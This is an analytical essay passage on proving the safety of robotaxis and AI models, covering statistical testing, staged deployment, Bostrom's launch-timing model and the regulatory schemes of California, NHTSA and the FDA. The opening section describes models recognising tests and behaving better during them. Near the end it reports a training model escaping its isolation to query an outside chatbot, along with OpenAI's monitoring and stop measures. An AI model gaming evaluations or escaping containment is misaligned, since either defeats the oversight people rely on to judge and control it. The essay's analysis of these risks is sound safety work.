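### If the model can recognize a test

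A language model may be able to tell a test from ordinary use and behave better during the test, whereas a car's crash rate doesn't improve because the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety is counting crashes. Haggstrom's *Full speed ahead!* points to growing evidence, including some from Anthropic's research, that current models are beginning to show this kind of situational awareness.

A larger test doesn't help if the model behaves differently when a question looks like a test. If it gives bad answers to 0.1% of those questions and 1% of the rest, a million test questions will measure the 0.1% precisely but won't reveal the 1%. Similarly, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them, so regulators' laboratory figures were accurate but understated emissions on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, whereas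 a model could learn to behave differently on tests without anyone intending it.

Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring emissions on the road. The equivalent for a chatbot is to check a sample of real conversations, as OpenAI did for its estimate of a 65% improvement. This works for harms common enough to show up in the sample and mild enough to learn from afterward, but it is a poor way to find out whether a model would help with a mass killing.

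### The delay argument at its largest

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen extends the argument about robotaxis to all of AI. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls the resulting preventable deaths "a form of murder."

Some delays would do harm. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year at Penda, so a six-month delay there would lead to about 11,000 more visits with such an error. But the word "any" is indefensible, because holding ChatGPT Health back for a month to fix its advice on emergencies would also slow AI down, and it might save lives. The manifesto includes no estimate of how many deaths a particular slowdown would cause, so we have nothing to weigh against the harm a particular system might do.

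The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, makes a far more careful case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human abilities, to risky surgery for a fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared our aims might cure aging and most disease.

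The simplest version of the argument assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence they would have 1,400, because everyone would keep the low death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. This break-even probability depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If superintelligence extended people's remaining lives only from 40 years to 60, it would fall to 33%.

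Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400) and *r* the rate at which the risk declines. Rearranging his formula shows that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Above that level, another year of research saves more expected life than people lose by dying during the wait.

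| Yearly reduction in risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years |

These figures probably overstate the harm of waiting. They assume a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% of people a year, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. At 0.8%, the 19% in the table falls to about 6%, and the best wait is longer. The true figure would be somewhat higher than 6%, because today's population will age and its death rate will rise.

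In Bostrom's more elaborate versions, valuing distant years less usually favors waiting longer, while expecting a much better life after launch favors launching sooner. In many of them, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then, before full deployment, pause for months or a few years, during which researchers can study the actual system. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military programs, and says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

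The most important assumption is that only people alive today count. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and Bostrom leaves that loss for later work. Haggstrom, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects that many living people care about future generations too, so the calculation leaves out part of what they want. Haggstrom also thinks that most people would refuse even a small risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life, and that nobody should take such a risk unless a solid majority of the world's population consents.

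Bostrom can answer that governments already give little weight to people who may live thousands of years from now, and that the old and the sick have a strong interest in speed. That is a good reason to count the deaths during a delay, but it doesn't answer the point about consent. Also, in the simple model, a 96% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to a certainty that 96% of people die, because both raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Few people would accept the second, so a gain in average life expectancy can't by itself justify the first.

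We can learn little about *x* from any present safety score. The scores measure how often existing models give certain bad replies, while *x* is the chance of a single event caused by a system that nobody has built yet. A 91% compliance rate in difficult conversations therefore doesn't mean a 9% chance of destroying humanity, nor does 99.9% mean 0.1%. The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues can't get from these scores to *x*, because it predicts how the same model will respond to more questions, not how a more capable model will behave. When one extreme outcome accounts for most of the expected harm, a good average over ordinary conversations is nearly irrelevant.

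Even tests designed for the purpose might not be precise enough. In one of Bostrom's models, a system with a 10% risk of catastrophe passes each safety test 90% of the time, and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time. If the two risks seemed equally likely beforehand and stayed constant, it would take about 25 consecutive passes to become 95% sure that the risk was the lower one, assuming the tests are independent and the system can't recognize them. If risk falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's basic formula implies launching the first system at once and delaying the second by about eight months.

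## Allowing deployment in stages

An official who doubts a favorable number can often approve part of a deployment and use it to find out whether the number holds. A robotaxi permit can limit how many cars operate, on which streets, at what hours and in what weather. When California banned Waymo from its freeways, it let the cars stay on city streets, where the evidence that they were safe was much better. An AI company can give a new model to its own staff first, then to some customers, and later to everyone.

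### What a limited launch is worth

A limited launch delays part of the benefit, so it is worthwhile only if it might reveal something that would change the decision. The value of information is how much the expected outcome improves when one can act on what one learns.

Suppose a robotaxi service at full size would prevent 20 serious crashes a year, but its software has a 10% chance of containing a hidden fault. At full size, that fault would cause 150 additional serious crashes before anyone found it. The company could instead run 5% of the fleet for six months and launch the rest only if no fault appears. If there is a fault, the small fleet has an 80% chance of exposing it, in which case the other cars stay off the road for the rest of the year.

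| First-year choice | Serious crashes prevented if there is no fault (90%) | If there is a fault (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch the whole fleet | 20 | −150 | 3 |
| Launch 5% for six months, then the rest | 10.5 | −37.5 | 5.7 |
| Don't launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If there is no fault, the limited launch prevents 0.5 crashes in the first half of the year and 10 in the second. If there is a fault, the small fleet causes 7.5 crashes, and there is a 20% chance that the fault goes undetected and causes 150 more. On average, the limited launch results in 2.7 fewer serious crashes than a full launch, even after counting the crashes it fails to prevent because of the delay.

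With these figures, the company should launch everything at once if the chance of a fault is below about 8%, and nothing if it is above about 22%. If a three-month launch would expose the fault just as often, starting small would be best from about 4% upward. But if the small fleet had no chance of exposing the fault, the limited launch would be worse than either alternative.

Limited launches do find such faults. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks, which the company first gave to a limited group of its own staff. The staff saw new kinds of failure that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company paused access and built new tests from the failures. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that staff later regained limited access.

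### Why reversible decisions need less proof

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974) that an irreversible choice should meet a higher standard. They considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could later restore.

Suppose developing the land is worth $10 million today or $9 million next year. Preserving it is worth either nothing or $16 million, with equal probability, and by next year everyone will know which. Preservation is worth only $8 million on average, so developing now looks better than preserving. But waiting is worth $12.5 million on average, because an owner who hasn't yet developed the land can preserve it if preservation turns out to be valuable and develop it if not.

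The same reasoning lowers the standard of proof for a permit that officials can quickly revoke. Suppose the harm from a year of a bad robotaxi service is ten times the benefit from a year of a good one. If a mistaken approval would last the whole year, the threshold formula requires a 91% probability that the service is safer than human drivers. If officials would notice the mistake and end the service after a month, the harm would be a twelfth as large, and the required probability would fall to 45%.

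Deploying in stages works only if people would notice a problem before most of the harm was done. A city can take robotaxis off the road in a day, but an attack through a software update could do its damage in minutes. Large deployments also become harder to reverse once people have sold their cars or a city has cut its bus lines. A company can switch off a chatbot it runs itself but can't recall a model that people have downloaded, so releasing a model for download calls for more proof.

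Delays can be hard to reverse too. A six-month hold with a fixed end date is easier to undo than a ban that makes a company close its local depot and dismiss its staff.

### Designing a stage

A stage should produce evidence that settles what happens next. For that, the official and the company need to agree on a plan and publish it before the cars start driving:

1. **The claim.** For example, on this city's streets, excluding freeways, the service has at most half as many injury crashes per mile as human drivers.
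2. **The exposure.** This is the number of miles needed to test the claim.
3. **The harms and near-misses.** Injury crashes decide the result. The company also reports events such as blocked ambulances, hard braking and cars entering closed lanes.
4. **The groups to check.** The plan names them in advance, and the launch area has to include them. A launch that avoids schools can't show that the cars are safe around schoolchildren.
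5. **The result that permits expansion.**
6. **The result that stops the service.**

Near-misses are useful because they happen more often than injuries, but a bad measure of them can mislead. California used to collect reports of every disengagement, meaning any time a test car left self-driving mode, even as a precaution. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles dropped these reports because they gave no meaningful insight into safety, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. The department now collects reports of failures that keep the system from driving reliably.

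The number of miles a service must drive depends on the claim being tested. Suppose the claim is that its injury crash rate is less than half of Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 per million miles, or below 1.885. By the rule of three, 1.6 million miles without an injury crash would be enough to show this with 95% confidence. But even a service as good as Waymo's, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, would have only about a one in three chance of driving that far without one, so a useful test has to allow for a few crashes.

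If the test allows five, human drivers at half the benchmark rate must have less than a 5% chance of having five or fewer. That requires a distance over which they would be expected to have 10.5:

10.5 / 1.885 = 5.6 million miles

A service as good as Waymo's would pass this test about 82% of the time. At 1,000 miles a week each, 200 cars would finish it in 28 weeks. Average human drivers would have about 21 injury crashes over the same distance, so the plan could set these results:

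| Injury crashes in 5.6 million miles | What the result supports, with 95% confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | At most half the human rate | Double the fleet |
| 6 to 13 | Below the human rate | Allow a smaller increase and keep testing |
| 14 or more | Neither claim | Keep the fleet at its present size or reduce it |

The company shouldn't have to drive all 5.6 million miles if the cars are plainly dangerous. The plan could pause the service after eight injury crashes in the first million miles. A service as safe as human drivers would have about a 4% chance of being paused, and one twice as dangerous would have about a 48% chance. Some single events should also pause the service, such as a car moving with a person underneath.

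The distance depends on the city. With Waymo's local benchmarks, the same test would take 3.1 million miles in San Francisco and 10.8 million in Phoenix, where people have fewer injury crashes. The test would also provide little evidence about serious crashes, since human drivers would have only about one in 5.6 million miles. Investigators should examine each serious crash.

### When old evidence expires

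The result of a stage applies to the software, roads, weather and fleet that produced it. Changing any of them weakens the evidence, but some changes weaken it more than others. Nearly all of the evidence still applies after an update to the passenger screen, whereas a new program for predicting how pedestrians move could make much of it irrelevant.

Waymo pools miles from different software versions to have enough for a reliable comparison, and notes that studies of automatic emergency braking often combine several manufacturers' systems. It decides whether a new release is safe through a separate process that checks the vehicle, its driving behavior and the company's operations against set criteria. Waymo explains in its safety case why passing those checks should be enough, and the crash record then helps show whether the process worked.

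A long run of good releases is therefore evidence about Waymo's process as well as its cars. It gives some reason to trust the next update, but the fault behind the school-bus recall got through the same process.

Reviewers can count an earlier version's miles at a reduced weight. Suppose the earlier version drove 20 million miles with 13 injury crashes, and reviewers judge that each of those miles is worth a tenth of a mile driven by the new version. They would count the earlier record as 2 million miles with 1.3 crashes, and the new version would need 3.6 million miles of its own to complete the test above. Statisticians call this a power prior. The one-tenth weight is a judgment, so reviewers should set it before they see the new results.

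Waymo's headline comparison doesn't cover freeways or snowy roads, so it should be discounted almost entirely when deciding whether to expand to them. If the fleet grows instead, the crash rate per mile may carry over while other evidence does not. A remote support team that can help 200 cars may be overwhelmed when a power cut stops 2,000 at once. A small launch can also look better than the full service if the company gives it more support staff per car.

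OpenAI has a rule of this kind for its safety reports. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* says the company must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if connecting the model to new tools or services increases the risk. It must also reconsider the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

### How existing schemes compare

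California has the most explicit stages for driverless cars. Under rules announced in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying for commercial deployment. It must drive 50,000 miles in each testing phase, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and prepare a safety case. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers.

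The 50,000 miles can reveal only gross faults. Human drivers would average about 0.19 injury crashes over that distance, and cars five times as dangerous would have a 39% chance of none. The decision therefore depends mostly on the safety case. The DMV asks the company to describe how its evidence supports the case but doesn't require all the evidence, which it says can be highly technical and voluminous. This keeps the paperwork manageable, but officials may not see the weak points.

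The rules are stronger after launch. Companies must report mileage, hard braking and stalled vehicles, and the DMV can restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or the weather it drives in. Since July 2026, police have also been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text* requires a company to apply to amend its permit if it wants to make certain changes to its service.

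Federal regulators have no such stages. US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, while in Europe, as Nolte and colleagues explain, manufacturers must first show regulators that an automated car is free of unreasonable risk. NHTSA mostly acts after launch, using crash reports, investigations and recalls. In June 2025 it stopped requiring reports of the most trivial damage, which Teoh and colleagues expect to save researchers a lot of work. But the change removed reports of minor scrapes that could have served as near-misses, and a fall in reported crashes after that date may not reflect an improvement in safety.

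The FDA has a better way to handle software that changes. Under guidance it finalized in December 2024, the maker of an AI medical device can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan lists the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one and what risks they could bring. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

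For example, a company that makes software for reading chest X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from a new scanner. The company could promise to release the new version only if it misses no more disease than the old one, overall and in each group named in the plan. A change outside the plan may need a new review. This approach would suit robotaxis, since a regulator could approve routine updates in advance and spend its time reviewing driving on freeways or in snow. However, a plan can't cover changes that the company didn't foresee.

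OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three stages for its most advanced models: research, use by staff and public release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model from the internet. When staff use the model, it has access to the internet and the company's source code, so OpenAI has to rely more on the model's behavior and on monitoring.

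OpenAI can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, not counting the time people take to give the order. On September 20, a model in training got around its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI says such jobs now stop automatically when its monitors detect a connection.

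OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard. OpenAI also reviews its own evidence, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board, whereas California and the FDA at least have someone outside the company decide.

### Keeping stages from becoming a permanent delay

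Each new stage gives opponents another chance to ask for more evidence, and an official can impose a ban without having to defend it by never approving the last stage. Measuring stages in miles rather than time reduces this problem, because a larger fleet finishes sooner. If a 200-car fleet doubles after each test of 5.6 million miles, the first five tests take 28, 14, 7, 3.5 and just under 2 weeks. A company that passed all five could go from 200 cars to 6,400 in just over a year. Some risks depend on the time of year, so officials might still require testing through one winter or one school term.

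The regulator also needs a deadline. It could have 60 days to decide after receiving the results, and be allowed to refuse only for a reason in the published plan or because of a newly discovered danger. By the earlier calculation of the harm from delay, each extra month of waiting leads to nearly two more serious crashes for a service that drives 100 million miles a year. Automatic approval after a missed deadline would be risky if the regulator is short of staff. It would be safer to let the fleet grow by a limited amount, say 25%, until the regulator decides.

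Companies also control most of the evidence, and they may leave out the worst part of a crash, as Cruise did. Auditors can compare a company's reports with insurance claims, police records and hospital data. If they pick 30 injury crashes at random from those sources and find all 30 in the company's reports, they can be 95% confident that the company is leaving out fewer than about one in ten of the injury crashes in those sources. The check would still miss crashes that no outside source records.

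The larger obstacle is that only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so the national data can't support this kind of test for other companies. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, warns that the present system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion." Teoh and colleagues coded crash descriptions by hand, which they say will become unsustainable as fleets grow. They want companies to report their mileage every month, by location and by whether a person was supervising. They also want the federal database to identify one main record for each crash.

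NHTSA could require monthly mileage reports nationally. Until it does, a state that controls permits can make them a condition of the first stage. California's new rules come close to doing this.
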